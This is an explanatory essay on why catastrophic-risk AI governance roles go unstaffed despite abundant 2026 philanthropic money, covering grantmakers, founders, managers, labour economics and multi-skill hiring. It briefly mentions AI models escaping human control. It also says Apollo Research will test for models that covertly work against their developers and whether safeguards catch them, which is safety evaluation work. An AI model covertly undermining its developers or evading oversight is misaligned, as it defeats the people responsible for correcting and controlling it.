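# Why some AI governance problems stay unstaffed even when money is available

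## What an unstaffed governance problem is, and how much money is available

Catastrophic-risk AI governance is work on laws, institutions, agreements and oversight to prevent very large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such harm could come from an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids or other critical systems, or AI models that escape human control. People in the field mostly draft rules for the companies that build AI models, check whether those companies follow them, and prepare agreements between governments. Charitable donors pay for much of this work. In 2026 they had far more to give than before, but almost nobody was doing some of the jobs they would gladly have funded.

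One such job is embedded assessor, someone who works for an outside organisation but examines an AI company's models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the terms for the first four organisations in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

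If two governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful AI models, each would want proof that the other was complying. Verification engineers work on the instruments and inspection methods that would provide that proof. Legislative advisers turn a concern about AI into a bill and explain the bill to the people who vote on it. Scorecard researchers compare the safety practices of AI companies and publish the results.

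*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, May 2026) lists gaps that include three of these jobs: a credible company scorecard, technology for verifying agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. Luke Muehlhauser is a grantmaker, a person who finds, assesses and recommends projects for a donor to fund. He works at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and governance, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. He wrote that dozens of new projects needed starting, and that for many critical gaps his organisation had received no good applications.

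### Four reasons for an empty post

A governance problem may have no staff because nobody has noticed it, which research and publicity can fix fairly cheaply. Informed people may instead have noticed the problem and judged it unimportant, and if they are right, it should stay unstaffed. Or people may want the work done but nobody will pay for it, in which case a donation solves the problem directly.

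An unstaffed problem is one that informed people want worked on and would fund, but that has no one, or far too few people, working on it full time. A structural barrier keeps it unstaffed, meaning a feature of the labour market, an institution or the law that leaves posts empty whoever applies. Government testing centres are an example. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and other countries have had trouble keeping staff. Governments want these institutes and their budgets cover salaries, so the trouble must come from something other than a lack of money.

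The four cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and asked how a funder could complain of idle money while they went short. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several general reasons. One was that an organisation may be able to use more money well and still fall below the return that Coefficient Giving expects from its grants. Such an organisation has an ordinary funding problem, even though the field has a great deal of money. So "funding is available" has to mean that a donor has said there is money for the particular position.

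Another reader made a sharper complaint, that employers in the field turn away qualified applicants for lack of "fit" and then announce a shortage of talent. Where that is true, the barrier is a hiring standard the employer could relax, not a structural one. The reader offered no data, only a strong doubt that any vacancy draws fewer than ten qualified people. But Muehlhauser's post was a recruitment notice, and he had an interest in persuading people to apply. Neither is enough to establish how many jobs stay empty for structural reasons, which would take evidence about the particular barrier.

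### The money in 2026

The most reliable figures are for grants that a funder has already approved. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported just over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare, and Smith put the expected total for 2026 at $2 billion. On these figures, AI's share of its giving would rise from about a third in 2025 to around half in 2026.

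Muehlhauser also gave a figure of about $1 billion for 2026. His figure covers AI grants funded by Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and he expected more from other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. The two $1 billion figures overlap heavily, so they shouldn't be added together, and neither includes a separate total for governance. The largest grants that Coefficient Giving singles out went to other work. Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems behave as intended, received $160 million, and Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, received more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years. Governance probably gets a minor share of the $1 billion, though even a tenth would be a lot for a field of its size.

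Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to deploy "tens of billions of dollars" in AI safety and governance over the next several years. That sum includes both gifts and impact investments, which are meant to earn a return, and no one has committed any of it.

Much of the expected new money comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, went through the company's filings five days later and found three separate pools:

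- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns, holds 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of the company. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November they were worth about $74 billion. The company has announced no timetable for giving the money away.
- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts would add about $53 billion, both at a price of $95 a share. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the flotation.
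- The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They bind nobody, and the founders may have to wait as long as a year to sell.

All these sums change with the share price. The first two pools together were worth $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion four days later. Only an unknown fraction of this money will go to AI governance. Anthropic has spoken of using the fund to soften the effects of AI on workers, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026), and has said that the fund will make no political donations. Employees will choose for themselves where to give, and many will first move their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor can recommend gifts to charities at any time.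 US law sets no minimum annual payout for each account.

The other large fortune belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In March 2026, its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That money is for four programmes. Three of them (disease research, jobs, and community groups) have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the fourth is "AI resilience". A few months later, Zaremba reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that his staff were completing more than $130 million of grants for AI resilience, which he divided into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Governance in the sense used here falls mainly under model safety, where Zaremba wants independent institutions that evaluate models, and public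 infrastructure for verifying that companies deploy them safely. The foundation has also promised $25 billion "in the years ahead" for disease research and resilience together.

| Source of money | Amount | Standing | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Forecast, much of it already committed | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
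| Dozens of philanthropists | Tens of billions over several years | Hope | AI safety and governance, including investments | Muehlhauser |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | Shares already in the fund, no timetable for gifts | Broad public benefit | Canelakes |
| Anthropic employees, with company match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Outside estimate of pledges | Donors' choice | Canelakes |
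| Anthropic founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Revocable pledge | Undecided | Canelakes |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 | Stated expectation | Four programmes, one of them AI resilience | Taylor |

In a widely repeated estimate from May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe said the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets for all causes. If the owners gave away a tenth each year, that would come to $37 billion. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, said in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

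### How many people there are

The best public count of the field comes from one person, Stephen McAleese, who lists organisations and estimates the full-time equivalent staff of each. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 49 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety (policy, governance and advocacy), with about 500 people between them. It estimates another 600 in technical research, for a total of 1,100. His count for 2022 was about 400.

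Readers immediately questioned the total. One commenter on McAleese's analysis thought dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese agreed to add those the commenter had named. Under Muehlhauser's post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writing in a personal capacity, said the method undercounts safety staff at AI companies and researchers at universities. The grantmaker expected even another reader's projection of 1,400 for May 2026 to be too low. In an earlier answer to the forum question *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese had suspected that academic numbers were growing faster than his lists could capture. The journalist Parmy Olson (2026) gave a much rougher estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writing that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

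Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. A professor who spends one day a week on AI law counts as a fifth of a full-time post under one method and isn't counted under another. The boundary is especially unclear in governance, because an official who handles AI along with telecoms and data protection may affect the outcome more than several full-time researchers. The figure of 500 is best treated as the minimum number of people in organisations set up for the purpose.

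The figure of 500 is a minimum, but it is enough for a comparison with the money. If each of those people costs $250,000 a year in salary, office and overheads, the whole non-technical field costs $125 million, an eighth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI in 2026. McAleese's trend line has non-technical staff rising by about 30 per cent a year, while Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course nearly to triple in 2026. Those commitments cover a partly different set of work and are inflated by the cost of computing. Even if the true headcount were three times as high, money would still be growing much faster than people.

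### What higher pay can do, and how fast

Economists describe the response of people to pay with the elasticity of supply. It is the percentage rise in the number of qualified people available when pay rises by one per cent:

Supply elasticity = percentage change in qualified people ÷ percentage change in pay

Suppose 50 people are qualified and available for a job, and the elasticity of labour supply is 0.4. If employers raise pay by 25 per cent, the number of people rises by 0.4 × 25 = 10 per cent, or five people.

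If pay was $200,000 before the raise, the employers spent $10 million a year on the original 50 people. A raise offered to newcomers soon has to go to everyone, so the employers now pay 55 people $250,000 each, or $13.75 million. The five additional people therefore cost $3.75 million a year, or $750,000 each. With an elasticity of 2, the same raise would have brought in 25 people at $350,000 each. Money can still add people when elasticity is low, but each one costs several times the advertised salary.

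Elasticity also depends on how long one waits. Over a few months, the set of qualified people is nearly fixed, and higher pay mostly moves them from one employer to another. For example, Taylor announced that the OpenAI Foundation had hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving as its head of life sciences, so Coefficient Giving lost a senior member of staff. That hire was in health research, but governance employers recruit from one another in the same way. Over five or ten years, students can choose a different degree and mid-career lawyers can retrain, so long-run elasticity is usually much higher.

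*Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), by Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, explains how a labor shortage can last even when pay is free to rise. American employers in the 1950s complained of a shortage of engineers and scientists, and Arrow and Capron argued that such shortages last because pay rises with a lag. Employers need time to see that they cannot hire at the old salary and to get a higher one approved, and they hesitate because existing staff will want the same raise. Meanwhile demand keeps growing, which raises the salary needed to fill the vacancies, so vacancies persist until pay catches up.

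In the simplest version of their model, pay rises each year in proportion to the number of vacancies, and vacancies settle at a steady level:

Vacancies = g ÷ (k × (s + d))

Here g is the number of posts that growing demand adds each year, k is the yearly rise in pay for each vacancy, and s and d are the numbers of people who enter and posts that employers drop for each extra dollar of pay. In an invented example, demand adds ten posts a year, and employers raise pay by $500 a year for each vacancy. Every extra $2,000 of salary draws in one person and leads employers to drop one post, so each extra $1,000 reduces vacancies by one. Vacancies then settle at 20, because 20 vacancies raise pay by $10,000 a year, which offsets the ten posts that demand adds. If employers raised pay twice as fast for each vacancy, vacancies would settle at ten. If demand stopped growing, they would gradually fall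 to zero.

Demand for people in AI safety and governance has been growing very fast, and on Arrow and Capron's account, fast growth leaves posts unfilled even without a structural barrier. A funder who reports that a post has been empty for six months has therefore shown only that the market hasn't caught up with demand. Showing a structural barrier requires identifying what stops higher pay and time from filling the post, such as a fixed salary scale or a permission that only a government can grant.

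Pay is also just one of the things that money buys. A donor can fund training, legal advice, a new organisation or someone's living costs during a long wait. Set against a given barrier, such spending can have five effects:

1. It can lower the barrier at once. A nonprofit that loses candidates over salary can make a better offer this month.
2. It can lower the barrier after a delay. A donor who pays for language study today will wait years for the first fluent graduate.
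3. It can leave the barrier unchanged because someone else decides. Only a government can grant a security clearance, its permission to see classified information, and it does not sell them.
4. The law may forbid the spending that would lower the barrier. US tax law penalises a private foundation, a charity with one or a few donors behind it, for earmarking a grant for lobbying.
5. It can raise the barrier. Coefficient Giving has long-standing ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and Smith notes that the connection has helped to make it a target for critics in the AI industry. A grant from such a source may cost the recipient a hearing with officials who share the critics' view.

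Many posts stay empty because of more than one barrier. The binding constraint is the barrier whose removal would fill more posts now. Removing the others has no effect until it is gone. Suppose a government laboratory has money to hire an engineer with a clearance, but it offers half of what companies pay and takes a year to process each application. An outsider who sees only the money and the empty post can't tell which barrier is binding. If plenty of engineers would accept the low salary but none has a clearance, doubling the pay would fill no posts this year. If cleared engineers exist but have all gone to industry, pay is the binding constraint and faster clearances would achieve little.

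## Grantmakers, founders and managers between the money and the job

Suppose a donor offers $3 million for a new group that would advise state legislators on AI bills. Someone first has to notice that no such group exists, work out what it should do, and find a person willing to start it. A funder then checks the plan and sends the money. The founder hires a manager or two, who hire and train the advisers. Perhaps eight people end up with jobs, months after the offer.

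The donation can stall at any of these steps. Nobody may be free to look for the gap. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) draws on two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He recalls that even a funder with a decade of experience had important areas that few people had ever examined, and that a week of looking into one could turn up grants worth making. Once someone has described the gap, nobody may be available to found the project. A founder with a good plan may then have to wait for funding. Hazell's team regularly rejected or delayed proposals that may well have deserved money, because nobody had time to assess them. After the money arrives, a founder without experienced managers can take on only as many junior staff as one person can supervise.

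### Reactive and active grantmaking

Reactive grantmaking, which Hazell calls "passive", starts with an application. The grantmaker reads it, investigates, and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues to approve. The project can change a good deal during this process. For example, the grantmaker may suggest a larger budget for one part, or hold back the second half of the money until the grantee reaches a milestone.

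In active grantmaking, the grantmaker forms a view of which risks matter most and who is already working on them, writes a description of the missing organisation, and pitches it to possible founders. A funder can also press an existing grantee to start a new line of work.

According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, creating an organisation by searching for a founder and a plan takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing old grants. An application already includes both, while a search may find neither. In an invented example, renewing a $2 million grant takes one week and setting up a $2 million organisation takes ten. A grantmaker with 40 working weeks could then renew $80 million of grants or set up $8 million of new organisations.

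Muehlhauser's team has nonetheless moved towards active grantmaking, because it received no good applications for many of the gaps it cares about. It closed an open call for proposals to free staff for this work, though he would have preferred to keep the call open as well.

### The case for a grantmaker shortage

Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He also wrote that hiring rounds routinely close with fewer people than planned. When a strong candidate declines an offer, the team often ends up with one fewer grantmaker, and the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. The harm he describes is mostly delay, which is much more serious for people who share his view that AI may transform the economy within a few years.

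Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He called this a 20-minute, low-confidence estimate. Counting programme leaders and advisers as well, he got 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people had to place $1 billion in a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

Hazell also found that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for catastrophic risks, including biosecurity, roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by another factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. The later growth works out at about 25 to 35 per cent a year. Grant spending grew much faster. The technical safety team alone made $40 million of grants in 2024, and Coefficient Giving expected that figure to pass $130 million in 2025.

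The pattern is similar at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants on AI and nuclear weapons. According to its job advert *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, Longview directed more than $70 million in 2025 and aimed to direct about $200 million in 2026, nearly three times as much. Its AI grantmaking team grew by only two thirds, from six grantmakers at the start of 2026 to ten people listed by November, including a chief of staff.

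### Which objections survive

These figures show that funding has grown faster than the number of grantmakers. More grantmakers would not necessarily solve the problem, and readers of Muehlhauser's post raised several doubts that they would.

In a comment, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each absorb $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons for such gaps besides the high return that Coefficient Giving expects. An organisation may want to depend less on one funder. It may have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, when nobody had time to reassess it, or it may be waiting for a renewal. The last two reasons result from a shortage of grantmakers. Alexander's five organisations would also take only $50 million in total, about a twentieth of Coefficient Giving's AI grants in one year. His objection shows that some money could move faster,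 but it does not resolve the larger problem.

Alexander also argued from his own experience. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary assessors, sometimes including him, who study applications for a month or two and direct millions of dollars. If that works, he asked, why does Coefficient Giving need to spend years searching for full-time staff? Muehlhauser replied that the fund, as far as he knew, almost always responds to applications, whereas most of the new staff time on his own team would go into strategy and active grantmaking. This is a good reason to want full-time staff for active grantmaking, but a much weaker one for assessing applications. If part-timers can assess applications well enough, Coefficient Giving could use them to keep an open call running while its full-time staff look for founders. Another reader pointed out that funders in other fields routinely rely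 on part-time outside reviewers. Independent reviewers may be harder to find in AI, where many experts work for companies or likely grantees.

Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's counts to 1,400 people working on AI safety and assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker handles about three organisations, which seems manageable. Some of the 1,400 also work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the useful comparison is between grantmakers and the people who could be working in the field if someone funded them. Renewals can also take substantial work, such as helping a grantee make a key hire.

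The ratio of 28 does little to settle the dispute, because it counts people who already have jobs, and the dispute is about organisations that don't exist yet. Abramovitch's other conclusion is harder to answer. If there is plenty of money and too few good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves. The two jobs do draw on the same people. Ben Goldhaber, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, incubated new organisations at the Future of Life Foundation before joining the funder in April 2026, according to his staff biography. His move meant one more grantmaker and one fewer person helping founders.

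Several readers asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't simply lower its standards, either by hiring the runner-up or by spending less time on each grant. On hiring, Muehlhauser answered that the organisation doesn't take people below its bar for "fit", partly because managers have little time to supervise them. One commenter later posted what he said was the rejection email from the same round. It mentioned more than 1,500 applications, although Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because there were too few. Both can be true if few of the 1,500 were good enough, but nobody outside the organisation can check. Coefficient Giving hasn't shown that people just below its bar do badly as grantmakers, and since each grantmaker handles $30 million a year in grants, even a somewhat weaker one could be worth hiring. The objection therefore still holds unless managers' time is what limits hiring.

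Hazell wrote in a June 2026 comment under Muehlhauser's post that, as far as he could tell, funders were already asking for less rigorous grant investigations than a year before. But a reader familiar with the administrative side noted that legal and operating costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size, so faster decisions don't remove all the work.

Applicants from political advocacy also complain that funders use no formal scoring and have few staff who have worked in politics. Many public grant programmes publish a scoring table before anyone applies. Some AI grantmakers resist this because applicants might chase the points, for example by booking dozens of useless meetings with congressional staff. A published table would still help applicants write better proposals and make it easier for funders to use part-time assessors. It would do little for active grantmaking, where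 there is no application to score.

Funders have partly accepted the point about political experience. In June 2026, Longview Philanthropy advertised one to three posts under the title *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, seeking people with backgrounds such as government, political campaigns or national security. Coefficient Giving has put Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, in charge of building a US AI policy team. A colleague welcoming him said that "very few people" have comparable experience across AI and national policy. But each extra requirement shrinks the pool of candidates. Five months after Longview's advert, its staff page listed only one AI grantmaker with a focus on US policy, and she was there before the advert. Staff pages can lag behind hiring, so this is weak evidence that the search failed.

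In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Aaron Scher raised the most important doubt about the case. He wrote that nearly every organisation believes it needs more staff, and that the value of more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works. Muehlhauser claims "strong success" but gives no figures. Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to describe.

The best-known example Hazell gives is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project with no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 people at a time. But students had already thought of the programme and started it, so its success supports funding small projects early rather than recruiting founders for projects that funders want. Outsiders have no good way to judge how much another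 active grantmaker would add until funders publish how many founder searches they began, how many founders they found, and what became of the organisations.

### Why founders are scarce, if they are

Muehlhauser also counts founders as a bottleneck, though a softer one, because grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer. Much of his team's success has come from people outside its usual network. Peter Favaloro, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had earlier given similar evidence from technical safety. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited funding in that field, but when his team tried to list the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

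The fullest account of the founder shortage is *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, attributes the shortage to temperament and status. The people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, while starting an organisation suits people who tolerate risk. Researchers also often get higher pay and more prestige than founders, and easier access to offices where funders spend their time. Kidd adds that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations because they feared that fast growth would lower the quality of the field.

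A nonprofit can't give its founder a share of the organisation, as an ordinary start-up can, so someone who is good at building organisations gives up a possible fortune, and usually a secure salary, by choosing AI governance.

Kidd warns that his post is less well supported than he would like and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest. His numbers concern training, where applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing by about 50 per cent a year while the number of employed researchers grew by 25 per cent. That gap may mean the field has too few organisations to employ people, but it could equally reflect limited money or a lack of good research ideas. Nobody has published a count of governance projects that had a funder and a plan and failed only because they lacked a founder. The evidence for a shortage of founders is anecdotal, and most of it comes from people who recruit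 or train them.

One critic of Kidd's post agreed that more people should start organisations but thought his arguments weak. A company with a bad product loses customers, the critic argued, while a safety charity can go on for years without learning that its work is useless, so its founder must understand the problem well from the start. Many founders produced by encouragement alone would lack that understanding and might end up selling services to the AI companies. This makes the shortage harder to fix, because the field could have plenty of willing founders and still lack people who can both run an organisation and tell whether its work matters.

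### Managers

A new organisation also needs people who can supervise others. Hazell wrote that Coefficient Giving has little trouble attracting bright young applicants but struggles to find people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who know AI safety and can set priorities and build a team. Muehlhauser disagreed with readers who concluded that every grantmaker must be senior, and pointed to colleagues who joined straight from university. But he agreed that a team can absorb only so many such hires before it needs another manager. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* had already described leadership capacity as "an increasingly important constraint".

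Part of the reason is that the field is young. McAleese counted about 400 people in AI safety in 2022, so few people can have spent six years in it by 2026, and many of those are researchers who have never managed anyone. Bad judgements are also harder to catch quickly in grantmaking than in research, where a manager can review a paper before it is published. Funders are therefore slow to let new staff work alone, and Hazell thinks Coefficient Giving has probably been too slow to hire as well.

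An invented example shows how this limits growth. Suppose a field has ten managers, each able to supervise four junior staff, for a total of 50 people. Each year one junior in eight becomes ready to manage. After a year there are 15 managers, who can supervise 60 juniors, so the field can grow to 75 people, or by 50 per cent, however much money comes in. If donations triple, most of the extra money stays unspent until there are more managers, or it funds teams that nobody is supervising properly.

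### What money can buy here

Paying grantmakers more would cost funders very little. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks* (2026) advertises salaries from $151,800 to $319,500. At the top of that range, the salary of a grantmaker who moves $30 million is about one per cent of that sum, so doubling the salary would cost only another one per cent. Higher pay might persuade some of the candidates who now turn down offers, though others would only move from one funder to another, as Hazell did in 2026 when he left Coefficient Giving for the smaller Astralis Foundation.

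Part-time assessors offer the quickest gain. A funder could pay experienced people in related fields to review applications for a few weeks a year, and give the best of them larger budgets over time. Peter Slattery suggested this kind of progression in a comment on Muehlhauser's post, starting with very small grants. The funder could see how people perform before hiring them, which is a better test than an interview. People who can't give up their jobs could also find out whether they are good at grantmaking.

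Money can also pay for founder searches and incubators, programmes that help founders shape a plan, meet funders and recruit their first staff. Kidd lists several with knowledge of AI safety, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the Constellation Incubator. He credits another, Halcyon Futures, with helping launch organisations such as AVERI, which works on independent audits of AI companies. He gives no success rates, and his list doesn't show how many of these organisations would have started without this help.

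A commenter with some experience of incubator work doubted the whole approach. He thought it was usually better to found one organisation yourself than to persuade others to found two, because a vision is hard to hand over and the most capable people are already busy. If he is right, funders should generally back people who already have a plan, and try to recruit a founder only when nobody has come forward to fill an important gap.

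None of this spending removes the need for experienced managers. An incubator needs people who have built organisations, and each organisation it launches needs more of them. The quickest way to add managers is to recruit them from government, law or ordinary charities and teach them about AI, which takes less time than turning a graduate into a manager. Longview Philanthropy already allows for some learning on the job, and says in its advert that it cares more about the level applicants could reach three to six months after joining than about their current level.

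## Jobs that need several rare skills or languages

Longview can give a new grantmaker a few months to catch up because the person mostly lacks knowledge of one field. Other governance jobs require two or three kinds of expertise that people normally acquire in separate careers. An engineer who designs inspections for an AI treaty may need to know how companies train large models, how someone could tamper with a computer chip, and what a government would accept in a negotiation. Thousands of people may have each of these skills while hardly anyone has all three.

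### How requirements multiply

Call the number of people with the job's main skill N. Each further requirement leaves only a share of them:

Suitable people = N × p1 × p2 × p3

Here p1 is the share of N who meet the second requirement, p2 is the share of that group who also meet the third, and p3 is the share of those still remaining who also meet the fourth.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 people are highly skilled in machine learning, the method behind modern AI. If 5 per cent of them have policy experience, 1,000 remain. If 5 per cent of those know hardware security (how to protect chips and other equipment from tampering), 50 remain. If 10 per cent of those would move to the city where the job is, five remain.

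Those five people have to serve every employer who wants this combination, and most of them already have jobs. If each has a one-in-five chance of considering a move in a given year, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them will (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Higher pay doesn't help much, because with the supply elasticity of 0.4 used earlier, a 25 per cent raise would add half a person.

The number of suitable candidates depends heavily on whether people who have one of the skills tend to have the others. Perhaps 5 per cent of all machine-learning experts know hardware security, but the share among those with policy experience could be quite different. It could be higher, because people who have worked on export controls for AI chips have had reason to learn about both policy and hardware security. If 20 per cent of 100 experts with policy experience know hardware security, there are 20 candidates.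 The share could also be lower, because someone who has spent ten years in a chip laboratory has had less time to work in a ministry. If it is only 1 per cent, there is one candidate.

| Change to the example | Calculation | People left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 | 5 |
| Policy and hardware security often go together | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 20 |
| They rarely go together | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.10 | 1 |
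| The employer teaches hardware security after hiring | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 | 100 |
| The employee can work from anywhere | 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 50 |

An employer that teaches hardware security after hiring can choose from 20 times as many people, because only one candidate in 20 already knows the subject. In general, dropping a requirement that a share p of the candidates meet multiplies the pool by 1 ÷ p. The best requirement to drop is therefore one that few candidates meet and that a capable person can learn quickly. Some of the 100 would turn out to be poor at hardware security, but even if half were, the employer would have ten times as many people to choose from as before.

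These calculations can't prove that a shortage exists. If all three shares are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result could range from less than one person to 40. The formula is more useful for comparing changes to a job, since the twentyfold gain from teaching hardware security is the same whether N is 20,000 or 60,000.

Extra requirements also make employers more likely to reject a suitable candidate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of posts and documents on hiring in the field, points out that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. If an employer tests three requirements separately, and each test passes 80 per cent of the people who meet that requirement, only about half of the suitable candidates pass all three.

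### What employers say they lack

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies two main needs in governance. Employers want people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and they want experienced political operators who know how to get a proposal through a legislature or a ministry. Both findings come from unpublished data, and neither includes a number of vacancies. The review reports surprisingly little recent public information on governance hiring and less confidence in this part of the field than in any other.

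The most detailed public account dates from 2023, when Sam Clarke interviewed people who were hiring in AI governance. According to the review's summary of his findings, nonprofits, think tanks and AI companies all wanted researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda, including on concrete policies. Some teams at AI companies also wanted people who could help put policies into practice. The newer demand for political operators may mean the field has moved from drafting proposals to getting them adopted, but two informal inquiries with different methods are weak evidence of a trend.

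The review also lists eight kinds of skill that governance jobs may require, including knowledge of how government works, the ability to deal with people across the political spectrum, clear writing, and deep knowledge of a subject such as AI hardware or China's AI industry. Few jobs need all eight. If half of the candidates had each skill, independently of the others, only one candidate in 256 would have all eight. The true share would probably be higher, because a person who writes well about policy is also more likely than average to understand government.

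Experience and commitment to the field seem to go together less often. According to the review, employers looking for senior operations staff to run hiring, finances and internal systems mostly find juniors who care about AI safety or seniors who don't. Many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. This evidence is anecdotal and covers all of AI safety, but it fits the arithmetic, since an employer can receive hundreds of applications and still have nobody to hire if each applicant lacks one requirement or another.

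The review's closest thing to hiring data is about information security, the protection of computer systems and their data. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, required information security skills. That figure comes second-hand from another analysis, and one job board isn't a fair sample of the market. But regulators and other governance bodies need some of the same people, so they have to compete with AI companies that can pay far more.

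Several requirements on the review's list have nothing to do with ability. People who work on US policy usually have to spend much of their time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy usually have to be in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a clearance, or a degree in law or policy. Spending on relocation can ease the location requirement, but it doesn't help a candidate who lacks a required degree. In the earlier example, paying for housing and helping a candidate's partner find work might raise the share willing to move from 10 to 20 per cent, which would double the pool from five people to ten.

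The review also reports that at least a few governance fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications. Those programmes may have found too few people who met the basic requirements, or they may have set the requirements too high, as one reader of Muehlhauser's post suspected employers in the field were doing. Employers could test whether their requirements are too high by hiring people who lack one required skill and recording how long they take to learn it.

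### Mandarin, a skill that takes years

Some skills take much longer to teach. An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI models would do little without China, so someone has to read Chinese rules and drafts, talk to Chinese officials and researchers, and judge what they mean. English speakers take years to learn to do this.

The U.S. Department of State trains diplomats at its Foreign Service Institute, which puts Mandarin in the hardest category of languages for English speakers. The institute's Mandarin course takes 88 weeks, or 2,200 class hours. Its Spanish and French courses take 24 to 30 weeks, according to the National Academies. The U.S. military's Mandarin course takes an average of 64 weeks, according to Goodfellow Air Force Base's *Student becomes the teacher* (2022). It is more than five months shorter because students work 35 hours a week instead of 25, but it still takes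 2,240 hours.

An analyst who studied ten hours a week alongside a full-time job would need more than four years to complete 2,200 hours. An employer could instead release the analyst for 88 weeks on full pay. At a salary of $120,000, that would cost about $200,000, plus tuition. A large funder could afford this, but the employer would be without the analyst for nearly two years.

Classes don't teach students which institutions matter or what people say unofficially. Americans have traditionally learned this by living in China, but far fewer now do. The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026) gives a peak of nearly 15,000 American students there in 2011/12. Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), the standard survey of students abroad, shows 11,639 in 2018/19, just before the pandemic, and 211 in 2021/22. The number rose to 1,749 in 2023/24,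 about 15 per cent of the level five years earlier.

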